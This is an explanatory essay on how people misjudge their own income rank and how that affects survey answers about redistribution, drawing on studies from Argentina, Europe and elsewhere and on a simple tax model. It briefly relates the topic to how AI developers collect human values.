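# How misjudging one's own position affects stated distributional preferences and the elicitation of human values

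## Why does it matter where people think they stand?

A distributional preference is a view about how a society should share income, taxes or other goods. Economists and political scientists mostly study these preferences through surveys, and many respondents misjudge their own place in the distribution. Suppose a woman in Buenos Aires is asked whether the government should raise income tax and divide the proceeds equally among all households. Seven in ten Argentine households have a higher income than hers, and she would receive more than she paid. But she believes she is richer than most, expects to pay more than she receives, and says no. Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz (2012), in *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution*, described how people who overrate their position may oppose a policy they would favor out of self-interest if they knew where they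 stood.

Her answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want rather than what their choices show. The interviewer cannot tell from the "no" alone whether she objects to redistribution or has misjudged how many households are poorer than hers.

Income rank is the share of a population with a lower income than one's own. In 2009, Cruces and colleagues surveyed 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires to find out what rank people believed they held. Interviewers told respondents that Argentina had 10 million households and asked how many had a lower income than theirs. If the woman in the example answers six million, her perceived rank is 60%. Her true rank is 30%, so her rank error (perceived rank minus true rank) is plus 30 percentage points. The error is negative for people who think they rank lower than they do. Many poorer respondents in the survey placed themselves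 too high, and many richer ones placed themselves too low.

### What can lie behind an answer

How much misjudging one's rank matters depends on why a person holds the view they state. The simplest motive is self-interest. A respondent who cares only about her own income supports a tax if she expects to get back more than she pays, a judgment based only on her own position.

People may also support redistribution out of self-interest because it insures them against future bad luck. Dimick, Rueda and Stegmueller (2018) explain the logic in *Models of Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistribution*. An extra dollar is worth more to a person when she is poor than when she is rich, so someone with a job can gain by giving up a dollar now in return for a dollar if she loses that job. She may therefore support a tax that costs her money this year. Her support depends on the range of incomes she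 thinks she might have. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok argued that people who expect to become rich have a reason to oppose heavy redistribution today. Present position matters here mainly because people start from it when they guess their future income.

Theories of concern for others differ in how much a person's own position matters. In one that Dimick and colleagues favor, a person weighs her own welfare against that of society as a whole. Moving a dollar from someone with $1,001 to someone with nothing raises total welfare, whoever is judging, so her own position affects only what the policy costs her. In the version that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a person dislikes gaps between her income and other people's, especially when others have more. Her position is then part of the concern itself, because if she wrongly places herself near the top, she will think many people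 above her are below her. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues have suggested another motive that depends on position, a fear of being last, which could lead people near the bottom to oppose help for those just beneath them.

Beliefs about effort and luck also affect distributional preferences. In a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, people accept income differences that come from work and want to undo those that come from luck or crime. A person at any rank can believe that income depends mainly on effort or mainly on luck. Any dependence on position is indirect. *Preferences for Redistribution* (Alesina and Giuliano, 2009) stressed the role of personal history in shaping attitudes to inequality, and a person's history also has a large effect on their position.

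Finally, principles of fairness do not refer to the person who holds them. Someone might think that everyone should have the same income, that market incomes are already just, or, like the philosopher John Rawls, that the best arrangement is the one that most benefits the worst off.

Surveys suggest that self-interest is a real motive for people's views on redistribution, but far from the only one. In answers from 135,704 people in Western Europe between 2002 and 2013, Dimick and colleagues found that support for government action to reduce income differences fell steeply as income rose. Yet almost 70% of respondents were in favor and about 16% against, and support extended well into income groups that stood to lose. In *Perceptions and Preferences for Redistribution*, Stantcheva (2021) reported from her own surveys that people's views of what is fair predicted their support for taxes much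 better than their beliefs about how much taxes damage the economy. In *Preferences for Income Redistribution in Unequal Contexts*, Franetovic and Castillo (2022) examined 131,787 responses from 17 Latin American countries and found no clear association between income and support for redistribution at given points in time.

The Latin American result could mean that people there do not answer out of self-interest, but selfish people who misjudge their own position would produce the same result. If the poor and the rich both believe they are somewhere in the middle, their selfish answers will look alike, and true income will predict little. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know where respondents believe they stand, as well as their true incomes and stated preferences. Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that beliefs matter. Engelhardt and Wagener, in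 *Biased Perceptions of Income Inequality and Redistribution*, found that democracies redistribute more where people perceive more inequality, while measured inequality showed no such link. That comparison does not show which motive the perceptions act on. Laboratory experiments can help separate the motives. *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* varied, among other things, whether inequality was earned or arbitrary, how uncertain people were about their own income, and whether the tax affected the person choosing it.

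### The self-interested answer, step by step

Economists have a more exact account of personal gain than of any other motive. Thomas Romer analyzed voting over a flat income tax in 1975, and Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, built the version that most later work starts from. In their model, people differ in productivity and choose how much to work. The government taxes all earnings at one rate and pays everyone the same sum. A higher rate takes more of each dollar earned, but people respond by working less, which leaves fewer dollars to tax. Meltzer and Richard pointed out that without this response, nothing would stop a poorer majority from voting to equalize incomes completely.

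A simplified form keeps the main result. Let *y* be a person's income, *m* the mean income in the society and *t* the tax rate. The person keeps (1 − *t*)*y*. If taxes did no harm, the equal payment to each person would be *tm*. To allow for waste, subtract *t*²/2 from the rate, which makes the payment (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*. The loss is small at low rates and grows quickly: a 10% tax wastes a twentieth of what it takes, a 100% tax wastes half. The person ends with

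(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*.

Raising the rate slightly costs her *y* and brings her (1 − *t*)*m*, per unit of tax. She wants the rate to go up as long as the second amount is larger, and she stops where the two are equal, which gives

*t* = 1 − *y*/*m*.

If her income is at or above the mean, she wants no tax at all.

Someone with an income of 20 in a society where the mean is 40 (thousands of dollars a year, say) has a preferred tax rate of 1 − 20/40, or 50%. At that rate she keeps 10, receives 15 and ends with 25, a gain of 5. If she mistakenly believes that the mean is 25, her preferred rate falls to 1 − 20/25, or 20%. Asked to choose between a 50% tax and none, she would then vote for none, because she would expect the tax to leave her with about 19.4. She wants as much money as possible in both cases, but her mistake about the mean leads her to oppose a tax she would otherwise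 support.

If she got the 20% tax she asked for, she would end up with 23.2, which is 1.8 less than she could have had. The loss is *m*/2 times the square of the gap between the rate she asks for and the rate that would serve her best, so a small error does much less harm than a large one. If she had believed the mean was 36, she would have asked for about 44% and lost only about 0.06.

People can also underestimate their relative position. A person with an income of 60 gains nothing from redistribution when the mean is 40. If he believes the mean is 75, he will ask for a 20% tax because he expects to profit from it, but it will cost him 4.8.

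The formula uses income relative to the mean, not rank, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the other. A rank error therefore changes a selfish person's answer only when it comes with a mistaken belief about average income. Suppose five households have incomes of 5, 15, 20, 30 and 130. The mean is 40, and the household with 20 has two of the five below it, a rank of 40%. If its members think the richest household earns 55, they have their own rank right but put the mean at 25, so they ask for a 20% tax instead of 50%. If they instead think the other four incomes are 5, 10, 15 and 150, they put their rank too high, at 60%, but they get the mean right and still ask for 50%.

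The two errors probably often occur together, because both can come from judging by the people one knows. *Social Segregation, Misperceptions, and Emergent Cyclical Choice Patterns* (Mayerhoffer and Schulz, 2023) simulates a population in which each person's belief about mean income is a blend of the true mean and the mean among their own contacts, who mostly have similar incomes to theirs. In the example above, a person whose contacts average 20, and who gives that average three quarters of the weight, will estimate the mean at exactly 25. Such people turn down some taxes that would leave them better off. The pattern also has some support outside simulations. *The Redistributive Consequences of Segregation* (Windsteiger, 2017) found in a US survey of about 600 people that the more respondents earned, the higher they put the national average.

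Meltzer and Richard set all of this aside by assuming that their voters were "fully informed about the state of the economy". They defended the assumption by arguing that voters need no detailed knowledge to notice that government and taxes have grown. That may be so, but the formula requires voters to know other people's incomes.

Motives that ignore one's own position partly protect against these errors. In the simplified model, a person who wants only to maximize society's total income will choose a tax rate of zero, whatever she believes about the mean, because every tax wastes something. A follower of Rawls will choose the rate that is best for the poorest. If the poorest person has an income of 5, that rate is 87.5% when the mean is 40, but a follower who believes the mean is 25 will choose 80%. The mistake lowers his choice by 7.5 points, compared with 30 points for a selfish person.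 In the model in *Perceptions of Inequality and Redistribution* (Iacono and Ranaldi, 2019), voters know the mean and their own income but misjudge the highest and lowest incomes in society. Selfish voters still choose the right rate for themselves, but voters who also dislike inequality choose the wrong one.

### From answers to values

A tax survey is one example of value elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what people value, whether by survey, vote or discussion. Aggregation combines many people's answers into one result. An election does both, because ballots record people's preferences and the count combines them. In Meltzer and Richard's model, majority rule produces the tax rate that the voter with the median income prefers, so if that voter misjudges the mean income, the error affects the tax rate everyone faces.

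Developers of AI models also gather people's values, in three main ways. They collect records of which of two or more outputs people judged better, called preference data, and train models on these records. They write down principles for a model to follow, often called a constitution, and sometimes ask members of the public to help choose them. They have also used deliberative forums, in which ordinary people discuss a question before giving their views. Surveys about tax provide only indirect evidence on whether misjudging one's own position affects the values gathered in any of these ways.

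All these procedures raise the question of what a stated preference reveals about a person's values when it rests on a false belief about oneself. Iacono and Ranaldi wrote that people with mistaken perceptions vote for a level of tax that is inconsistent with their "real preferences". That seems right for a purely selfish voter, whose aim is fixed and whose error affects only the tax rate chosen to achieve it. But the answer does not reveal who is a purely selfish voter. Suppose three people each tell an interviewer that the tax rate should be 20%, in a society where the mean income is 40. The first earns 20, wants as much money as possible and thinks the mean is 25. The second also wants as much money as possible, but earns 32 and knows the mean. The third earns 20 and knows both the mean and that a 50% tax would pay her more, but thinks that people should keep most of what they earn. Learning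 the true mean would move the first person's answer to 50% and leave the other two at 20%.

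## How far do people misjudge their income rank, and why?

The number of respondents in a real survey who resemble the first of these three people depends on how common and how large mistakes like hers are. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that measure rank error.

### How large the errors are

In Buenos Aires, Cruces and colleagues found that only about 15% of respondents put their household in the correct tenth of the national income distribution. Some 30% put it too high and 55% too low. More than 55% of all respondents were wrong by two tenths or more. Almost half chose the fifth or sixth tenth. On a scale from 1 for the poorest tenth to 10 for the richest, households in the poorest fifth of the country placed themselves at 4.60 on average, about three tenths too high. Those in the richest fifth placed themselves at 6.48, almost three tenths too low. Greater Buenos Aires is richer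 than the rest of Argentina, so the sample had more households in the upper half of the national distribution than in the lower, which helps explain why underestimates were more common.

Most Swedes underestimate their income rank, as Karadja, Mollerstrom and Seim (2017) found in *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*. They then told some respondents their true rank to see whether their views on redistribution changed. Kulic, Griaznova and Clerici (2026), in *(Mis)perceptions of individual position in national and global income distribution*, report that 68% of Swedish respondents placed themselves more than 10 percentage points too low, and 6% more than 10 points too high. Of the 74% who missed by more than 10 points, 92% placed themselves too low. Part of the reason may be that respondents and researchers had different populations in mind. A worker who compares himself only with other workers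 will seem to underestimate his rank if the researchers also count students and pensioners.

Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, avoided that problem in Denmark by asking people to compare themselves with others born in the same year. They surveyed 9,415 Danes aged 45 to 50 and linked the answers to tax records for both the respondents and the people they compared themselves with. Respondents watched a video that explained percentiles with a ladder and 100 stick figures. They then guessed the median income of several groups they belonged to and placed themselves on the ladder for each.

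The Danish errors were smaller than those in Argentina. About 45% of respondents guessed the median income of their birth cohort to within 10%. People at the 20th percentile among those their age in their municipality put themselves at about the 30th. Respondents did worse when comparing themselves with others in their sector or workplace. In both cases, those at the 20th percentile put themselves above the 40th on average. The video and the narrow comparison probably helped, and the sample was somewhat richer and better educated than the people the researchers invited, so Danes in general may do less well.

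Hvidberg and colleagues used the name "center bias" for people's tendency to believe they are closer to the middle of a distribution than they are. This differs from believing that one is middle class, because people at both ends of a well-paid sector also place themselves too close to its middle, which is a high income by national standards.

Douenne, Sund and van der Weele (2024), in *Do People Distinguish Income from Wealth Inequality?*, surveyed 4,501 people in the Netherlands and matched most of them to official records of their income and wealth. Each extra percentile of true income rank was associated with an average increase of only 0.31 percentiles in perceived rank. For wealth, the increase was 0.27. Even the people with the lowest incomes placed themselves at about the 40th percentile on average.

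Poor people's guesses varied around the average of 40. Roughly seven in ten Dutch respondents in the poorest tenth by income knew they were in the poorer half of the population, while 28.9% placed themselves in the richer half. In the richest tenth, 20.6% placed themselves in the poorer half. Mistakes about wealth were more common. Of the least wealthy tenth, who own nothing or have debts, 34.1% thought they were in the wealthier half. People seem to judge their wealth partly from their income. When Douenne and colleagues considered both together, true income rank predicted perceived wealth rank almost as strongly as true wealth rank did.

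Answers varied least with actual income in Italy, where Kulic and colleagues asked 11,975 people in late 2024 and early 2025 what percentage of Italians had a lower income than theirs. Respondents in the poorest tenth said 46% on average and those in the richest tenth said 57%, a gap of 11 points where the true gap is about 90. When the same people placed themselves in the world distribution, those in the world's poorest tenth chose the 51st percentile (they were at about the 6th) and those in its richest tenth chose the 65th (they were at about the 96th).

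Kulic and colleagues had no tax records, and the incomes people reported in the online survey, which ranged from about 17 cents to €160,000 per adult per month, must contain some large mistakes. Such mistakes make people look more confused than they are. If a woman with a middling income leaves out a digit when reporting it, she is placed in the poorest tenth, and her correct belief that she is in the middle counts as a huge overestimate. The survey incomes also leave out public benefits in kind, which the global figures include, so Italians look poorer in the world ranks than they are. The true gap in perceptions between rich and poor Italians is therefore probably wider than 11 points.

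### Judging a country by the people one sees

Nobody sees the incomes of a whole country, so Cruces and colleagues treat judging one's rank as estimating a distribution from a sample. Let *F*(*y*) be the true rank of a household with income *y*. Its members do not know *F*, but they know something about their reference group, the people whose incomes they see and compare with their own, such as neighbors or co-workers. Let *G*(*y*) be the share of that group with an income below *y*.

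A careful person would adjust for how the group differs from the country. Someone who treats the group as a fair sample of the country will answer *G*(*y*), and the rank error will be *G*(*y*) − *F*(*y*). Such a person will rank themselves too low if the group is rich, because fewer people in it fall below any given income than in the country as a whole, and too high if the group is poor.

In a hypothetical country of twenty households, two households have each annual income from $10,000 to $100,000, in steps of $10,000. Ten households live in a rich neighborhood and have incomes, in thousands of dollars, of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100 and 100. The other ten live in a poor neighborhood and have incomes of 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Each neighborhood has one household with an income of $60,000. Ten of the country's twenty households have less, so both have a true rank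 of 50%. If each judges its rank from its own neighborhood, the one in the rich neighborhood sees two poorer households out of ten and answers 20%, while the one in the poor neighborhood sees eight and answers 80%.

Now suppose a researcher averages the answers at each income. Households with an income of 30 all live in the poor neighborhood, and they answer 40% when the correct answer is 20%. Households with an income of 90 all live in the rich neighborhood, and they answer 60% when the correct answer is 80%. At incomes from 40 to 70, the errors in the two neighborhoods cancel out. The researcher would find center bias, even though nobody in this country favors middle answers.

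These households also get the mean wrong. Average income is 55 in the country, 76 in the rich neighborhood and 34 in the poor one. A selfish household in the poor neighborhood with an income of 40 thinks it earns more than the mean and asks for no redistributive tax, though its best rate is about 27% by the formula in the previous section.

Whether people rank themselves too high or too low depends on how much their neighbors earn. In a middle-income neighborhood, low earners see hardly anyone poorer and rank themselves too low, while high earners see hardly anyone richer and rank themselves too high. Center bias appears only because people tend to live near others with similar incomes.

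That same tendency makes the mechanism hard to test. In Italy, for example, the average true rank was 57 or 58 in Lombardy, Veneto and Emilia-Romagna, and 39 in Calabria, Basilicata and Sicily, but the average perceived rank was between 48 and 52 in all six regions. The average would be close to 50 everywhere if everyone reported their rank within their own region, but also if people chose the middle for some other reason.

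For a sharper test, Cruces and colleagues separated a household's national rank from its rank within its own part of Greater Buenos Aires. National rank alone clearly predicted where people thought they stood, but its effect fell to almost nothing when they added local rank. Respondents one decile higher in the local ranking placed themselves about 0.22 of a decile higher in the national one. This figure hardly changed when they controlled for education, age and type of job, which makes it less likely that local rank was merely a proxy for income that the survey had measured badly. Local rank was less strongly related to perceived national rank among the 38.5% of respondents who said they had friends and co-workers from all social classes.

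This is good evidence that people extrapolate from those around them, but not that extrapolation explains most of the error. If people simply reported their local rank, their answers would have moved up by a full tenth of the distribution, but the measured effect is about a fifth of that. Some of the gap must come from the measure, since a locality only roughly represents the people someone knows. The group that matters may also differ between countries. In a Japanese internet survey, *Information of income position and its impact on perceived tax burden* (2021) found that rank among people with the same education predicted perceived rank, while rank in the other groups it considered did not.

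The more Danish respondents earned, the more they thought others earned, which also fits the mechanism. For each extra 10,000 kroner of their own income, their guesses were about 1,200 kroner higher for the median income of their birth cohort and about 2,900 kroner higher for the median of their sector.

The errors about co-workers are harder to explain this way, because people who took their workplace as a sample of the country would still know their rank at work. Yet Danes were worse at placing themselves among their colleagues than among their neighbors or former schoolmates. The most natural explanation is that people know the pay of only a few colleagues, mostly those in jobs like their own. Hvidberg and colleagues found some support for this. Managers, people in highly unionized workplaces, and people who had been in the same workplace for at least three years were more accurate than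 others. Where pay is hidden, people appear to rely on what they can see. Respondents with a more expensive house or car than their income would suggest tended to overestimate their income rank among their neighbors.

The mechanism also fits the survey data poorly at the extremes. In the twenty-household country, the poorest households make no error because they see that nobody in their neighborhood earns less than they do. But in the surveys, the poorest people make some of the largest errors. Either their reference groups consist almost entirely of people like themselves, or something else is raising their answers.

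### Other explanations for the same pattern

Some of the tendency to guess too close to the middle could come from the scale itself, because people at the very top can only err by guessing too low and people at the very bottom by guessing too high. Random errors alone would therefore make average perceived rank too low at the top and too high at the bottom, even if nobody had a systematically distorted picture of other people's incomes.

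Random errors can pull the average answer toward the middle of the scale without moving the median. Suppose half the people at the 100th percentile underestimate what others earn and half overestimate it. Those who underestimate still answer 100, because the scale stops there, while those who overestimate answer lower, so the average falls but the median stays at 100. In the Danish data, the medians moved toward the middle just as the averages did. Random errors would also have produced clusters of answers at both ends of the scale, which Hvidberg and colleagues did not find. The guesses in kroner are further evidence against random error as the explanation, because people at any rank can guess the median income too high or too low.

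People might also be wrong about their own income, or unwilling to report it truthfully. In Denmark, about 70% of respondents reported an income within 10% of the figure in their tax records, and the errors did not follow any pattern from poor to rich. People who came within 5% of the recorded figure showed nearly the same center bias as everyone else. So misreported income cannot be the main cause in Denmark, though it may well exaggerate the errors in surveys without such records, such as the Italian one.

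Poor respondents may also know their rank but hide it out of embarrassment, and rich ones may hide theirs to avoid sounding boastful. Income records can't rule this out, because they don't show what a person privately believes. The Danish guesses about the median make this explanation less plausible, though, because a person who wants to hide a low rank has no obvious reason to understate what other people earn.

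Uncertainty is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Someone who has no idea where they stand may say "the middle", just as people say "fifty-fifty" about an event they know nothing about. Cruces and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a separate survey of 302 people in and around La Plata, a city near Buenos Aires. Interviewers asked respondents for their household's rank, then how sure they were of the answer. Just over half were not sure at all or only somewhat sure, but people who had placed their household in the fifth or sixth tenth of the income distribution were no less sure than the rest.

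This result is evidence against the idea that people give a middle answer as a polite "don't know". They may still have a vague sense of their position and shade it toward the center without noticing. Douenne and colleagues suggest that such uncertainty may help explain why Dutch answers vary so little between rich and poor. The Danish figures are also consistent with this. At all but the very highest and lowest incomes, the average guess of the cohort's median was within 5% of the truth, and near the middle of the distribution a 5% difference in income corresponds to only about six percentiles. Such small errors about other people's incomes do not obviously explain why someone at the 20th percentile would place themselves at the 30th, let alone the 40th. People probably both draw on a skewed sample and hedge toward the middle because they know the sample is poor.

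### Income rank or social status?

All the surveys described so far asked directly about income, but most international comparisons use a question that doesn't mention it. The question comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running set of surveys that ask the same questions in many countries. Respondents are told that some groups in society tend to be toward the top and others toward the bottom, and are asked to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder.

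In *Knowing one's place?*, Wiesner and Iturra-Sanhueza (2026) used this ladder to compare 31,368 people in 29 countries. They subtracted each person's income decile from their rung and counted a gap of two or more as a misjudgment. The gap varied widely in size and direction. On average, Finns placed themselves about one rung above their income decile, South Africans placed themselves almost two rungs below, and Austrians and Britons chose the rung that matched. In Bulgaria and Venezuela, income hardly affected which rung people chose.

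In countries where the richest tenth receives 45% of income, one study found that 87% of people in the top third by income misjudged their position, 14 percentage points more than in countries where the richest tenth receives 25%. People in the bottom third were about 12 points less likely to misjudge theirs in the more unequal countries. At every income level, people in the more unequal countries placed themselves on lower rungs. The study was testing a common extension of the reference-group mechanism, which predicts that inequality drives rich and poor into separate neighborhoods, schools and workplaces, so that both groups see narrower samples of people and misjudge their position more. The results support this prediction only for the rich.

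The apparent link with inequality may instead reflect national income, since unequal countries also tend to be poorer. When Wiesner and Iturra-Sanhueza allowed national income to affect rich and poor people differently, the differences between income groups were no longer statistically significant, although they reappeared with another measure of national income.

The ladder question may not even measure beliefs about income rank. Anderson (2025), in *An Unreliable Ladder*, examined this using existing survey data and interviews in which 36 British adults thought aloud as they answered the ladder question. Many found the wording puzzling, and they interpreted it in different ways. Economic resources were the most common basis for choosing a rung, but people also chose middle rungs for reasons unrelated to misjudging their income. Anderson concludes that researchers cannot treat the answer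 as a perceived income decile and should revisit findings that depend on doing so. One of these is Engelhardt and Wagener's result that democracies redistribute more where people perceive more inequality, because they derived perceived inequality from the same ladder.

The ladder might produce the cross-country pattern even if nobody is mistaken. In the five-household society of the previous section, with incomes of 5, 15, 20, 30 and 130, the household with 20 is in the middle by rank but much closer to the bottom than the top in money. If its members think of the ladder as running from the poorest way of life to the richest, they will rightly choose a low rung. The richer the richest household becomes, the lower that rung will be. Wiesner and Iturra-Sanhueza acknowledge that status and income are different things, and they found similar patterns when they replaced income with education or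 occupational prestige. Those results strengthen their finding about status, but they don't show that the rung people choose measures what they believe about their income.

The direct questions in Argentina, Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark are therefore better evidence of center bias than the 29-country comparison, even though they cover far fewer countries. It is still unclear whether people in unequal countries misjudge their income rank more than people elsewhere.

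### Beliefs about the very rich

People can know their own rank and still be badly mistaken about the top of the distribution. Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011) asked Americans what share of the country's wealth each fifth of the population held, from richest to poorest, and concluded that people greatly underestimate inequality. Later studies have found both underestimates and overestimates. Part of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked, because people answer more accurately when asked for a group's average income than for its share of the total.

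Whether people overestimate or underestimate inequality also depends on whether the question is about income or wealth. Douenne and colleagues asked Dutch respondents how much of the national total goes to the richest tenth. The average guess for income was 46%, when the actual share was 26%. For wealth it was 50%, when the actual share was 62%. Respondents therefore overestimated income inequality and underestimated wealth inequality, on average, even though their guesses for the two were similar.

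Szaszi, Habibnia and colleagues (2024), in *Selective insensitivity to income held by the richest*, argue that the largest error concerns the top 1%. In two surveys, Americans estimated how much a household in their county needed to earn to reach various percentiles. They put the threshold for the top 1% much too low, but made no error that large at lower percentiles. Letting them bet money on their accuracy did not reduce the error. Respondents in the top tenth were more accurate, perhaps because they know more rich people, but still guessed too low.

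Szaszi and colleagues tested whether limited contact with the rich explains the error by showing 455 participants every income in a fictional society of 100 people. Participants clicked through the incomes one at a time, then estimated the average income of each fifth of the society. They did the same for a second society that was identical except that the richest person earned far more. The true average for the top fifth differed between the two societies by about $254,000, but the typical participant's estimates differed by only $50,000. Whether the richest person received 35% or 50% of all income made no detectable difference. In a further experiment, when the extra money went to the nine people just below the richest, participants did not underestimate the top fifth's average income.

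A skewed sample of acquaintances cannot explain this, since participants had seen the whole society. The researchers suspect that people stop feeling the difference between very large numbers. Ratings of emotional response differed as much between $593,000 and about $3.6 million as between $58,000 and $121,000. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because the rating scale was capped at 100, while incomes have no upper limit. Each income also appeared on the screen for only a second and a half, and it is easy to give too little weight to one enormous figure among a hundred when estimating an average.

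Misjudging top incomes affects tax preferences because a few very high incomes raise the mean. In 2020 the top 1% of Americans received about 19% of all income. Suppose a woman has half the mean income and knows her rank exactly, but thinks the top 1% receive half of what they actually do. She will then underestimate the mean by 9.5%. In the simplified model, this lowers the tax rate she asks for from 50% to about 45%. Her mistake is much smaller than that of the household in the poor neighborhood, and information about her rank would not correct it.

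## Do people ask for something different once they learn their true rank?

Researchers have tried to measure how much rank errors matter by correcting them. In an information treatment, a random half of survey respondents learn a fact, such as their true income rank, before giving their views on redistribution. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between their answers must come from learning the fact. The correction should change the answer of a woman who opposes a tax only because she thinks she is richer than most, but not that of a woman who opposes it on principle.

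### What a correction can reveal

Cruces and colleagues expressed the logic in a short formula. Let *r* be the rank a person believes she holds, *q* her true rank, and *d*(*r*) the support for redistribution she states when she believes her rank is *r*. Learning *q* moves her belief by an amount *u*(*r*, *q*), which is negative if she had placed herself too high and positive if she had placed herself too low. Her support then changes by

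*d*(*r* + *u*(*r*, *q*)) − *d*(*r*).

Her belief will usually move by less than the full error, since few people abandon a belief entirely on an interviewer's word.

Suppose that the woman in Buenos Aires who puts her rank at 60% when it is 30% cares only about her own income, and that the correction moves her belief halfway, to 45%. If the government proposes to tax the richer half of households and pay the poorer half, she will switch from no to yes. If it proposes to pay only the poorest 40%, she will still say no, although she would receive the money.

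This makes it hard to interpret a survey in which people do not change their answers. They may not have believed the interviewer, in which case *u* is zero, or they may have believed the interviewer but want the same policy at either rank, in which case *d* is flat. Cruces and colleagues pointed out that a null result does not distinguish between these two cases. People may also have accepted part of the correction, but not enough to change their answer, as the woman does with the 40% program. Anyone who wants to know what people value needs to know which of these happened, because an answer may still rest on a mistake if *u* is zero, but does not depend on where the person thinks she stands if *d* is flat.

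An average can also hide the effect of the correction. If people who ranked themselves too high then ask for more redistribution, and people who ranked themselves too low ask for less, the average for the whole sample may hardly move even though everyone changed their answer. Ideally, researchers would estimate the effect separately for every combination of perceived and true rank. With ten deciles there are 100 combinations, so a survey of 1,100 people has about 11 in each, of whom five or six hear the truth. Cruces and colleagues therefore used only three groups: people who had placed themselves too high, too low, or in the right decile. The last group learned nothing new, so a change in their answers would have meant that the interviewer's remark was influencing people in some way other than by correcting them.

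### More help for the poor in Buenos Aires

In the Buenos Aires survey, interviewers told the treated half of respondents how many million households had a lower income than theirs, according to university studies, and whether this was more or fewer than they had guessed. Afterward, all respondents said whether the government should help the poor by giving them money, food, or a job. At the time, Argentina was debating cash payments to poor families, which the government introduced eight months later.

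Support was 14.7% for money, 33.5% for food and 98% for jobs. The main measure, the average of the three answers, was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who had placed themselves too high, learning their true rank raised it by 0.071, after controls for characteristics such as age, education and type of job. That is a large effect for a single remark by an interviewer, given that the poorest and richest fifths of households differed by only 0.11 on the same measure. Almost everyone already favored jobs, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the questions about money and food, at about 10 percentage points each.

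However, the estimate is fragile. Without the controls it was 0.029, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Controls usually make an experimental estimate more precise without changing its size much, so the jump from 0.029 to 0.071 suggests that the treated and untreated people in this group happened to differ in other ways. Cruces and colleagues argued that those differences had hidden part of the effect, and they may be right. But among people who had guessed their rank correctly, and so learned nothing, treated people scored 0.036 higher than untreated people. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the 0.029 estimated without controls among people who did learn something.

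Two other results make the finding more credible. The effect was larger among people who had overestimated their rank by more than one decile, and in this group it was statistically significant on the main measure even without controls. The researchers also asked whether people had given to charity in the past year, which the treatment could not have changed, and found no significant difference between the treated and untreated halves. If the interviewer's remark had merely shamed people into sounding generous, more of the treated half would probably have said yes.

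People who had placed themselves too low did not change their answers when they learned they were richer than they thought. Cruces and colleagues offered an explanation for each part of the formula. Among people who received no correction, support for giving money to the poor was highest among those who placed themselves in the bottom three deciles and followed no steady pattern above that, so *d* may be roughly flat for someone who moves from the middle to the top. Alternatively, *u* may have been close to zero, because people who underestimate their rank tend to be richer and better educated. In the follow-up survey in La Plata, better-educated people were surer of their guesses.

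### Opposite political patterns in Sweden and Germany

In Sweden, the people who changed their answers were those who learned they were richer than they had thought. Karadja and colleagues found that they wanted less redistribution, as self-interest would predict. The effect came from people already on the political right, while people on the left did not react. Bublitz (2016), in *Misperceptions of income distributions*, noted that the two groups differ in whether they think effort or luck determines economic success. This might explain the pattern, because people who think the rich were mostly lucky have a reason to support redistribution whatever their own rank, while people who think incomes are mostly earned may have supported it only as long as they expected to gain.

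A later experiment in Germany found the reverse. Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia (2019) surveyed 1,392 people in their homes in fall 2017 for *Your Place in the World*. Respondents guessed their income rank in Germany and in the world, and could win €20 for each guess that was correct to the nearest percentile. Half of them then saw a graphic of their true rank in both. Everyone answered questions about redistribution on a tablet that the interviewer could not see, which should have reduced the temptation to please the interviewer.

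Fehr and colleagues used the size of each person's error instead of sorting people into three groups. They compared treated and untreated people who had made similar errors, and estimated how much support changed for each percentage point of correction. In the sample as a whole, learning one's national rank had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Among people left of center, about a third of the sample, learning that they ranked 10 percentage points higher than they thought lowered support for redistribution within Germany by 0.079 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.) If the effect is the same in both directions, a left-leaning person who thought her rank was 60% and learned it was 30% would raise her support by about 0.24 standard deviations. People in other studies have typically moved their beliefs only about halfway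 toward a figure they were given, so a complete change of belief could have twice the effect.

The estimated effect was close to zero among people in the center and on the right. The estimate was precise enough that a fall even half as large as the one among people on the left is unlikely.

People on the right may still have responded to the news. Respondents also divided €50 between themselves and a poor German household, and another €50 between themselves and a poor household in Kenya or Uganda, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of these decisions. Right-of-center respondents who learned that they ranked 10 points higher in Germany gave more, by 0.081 standard deviations to the German household and 0.105 to the African one. Giving money away costs the giver, so it reflects generosity alone, while support for redistribution mixes generosity with self-interest. Fehr and colleagues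 suggested that the two motives may have offset each other on the right. In the formula, *d* can be flat because two strong responses to position cancel out.

Self-interest does not easily explain the results on global redistribution. How much a German would lose from it depends on her rank in the world, which respondents underestimated by 15 percentage points on average. Yet correcting this error had no detectable effect on support for global redistribution, giving to poor households abroad, or views about globalization and immigration. Among left-leaning respondents, however, learning that they ranked 10 points higher within Germany than they had thought lowered support for global redistribution by 0.092 standard deviations. They seem to have judged how rich or poor they were by comparing themselves with other Germans, even though national rank has little bearing on what they would gain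 or lose from global redistribution. If so, the effect on national redistribution may not come from a calculation of personal gain either. This would fit an experiment by Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues, cited by Bublitz, in which people supported redistribution less after the researchers misled them into feeling higher in status.

It is unclear why the right reacted in Sweden and the left in Germany. Ideology may work differently in each country. The true effects may also be small everywhere, in which case chance would largely determine which political group shows one. Fehr and colleagues asked about politics before giving any information, so the treatment cannot have changed who counted as left or right, but small groups can still differ by chance.

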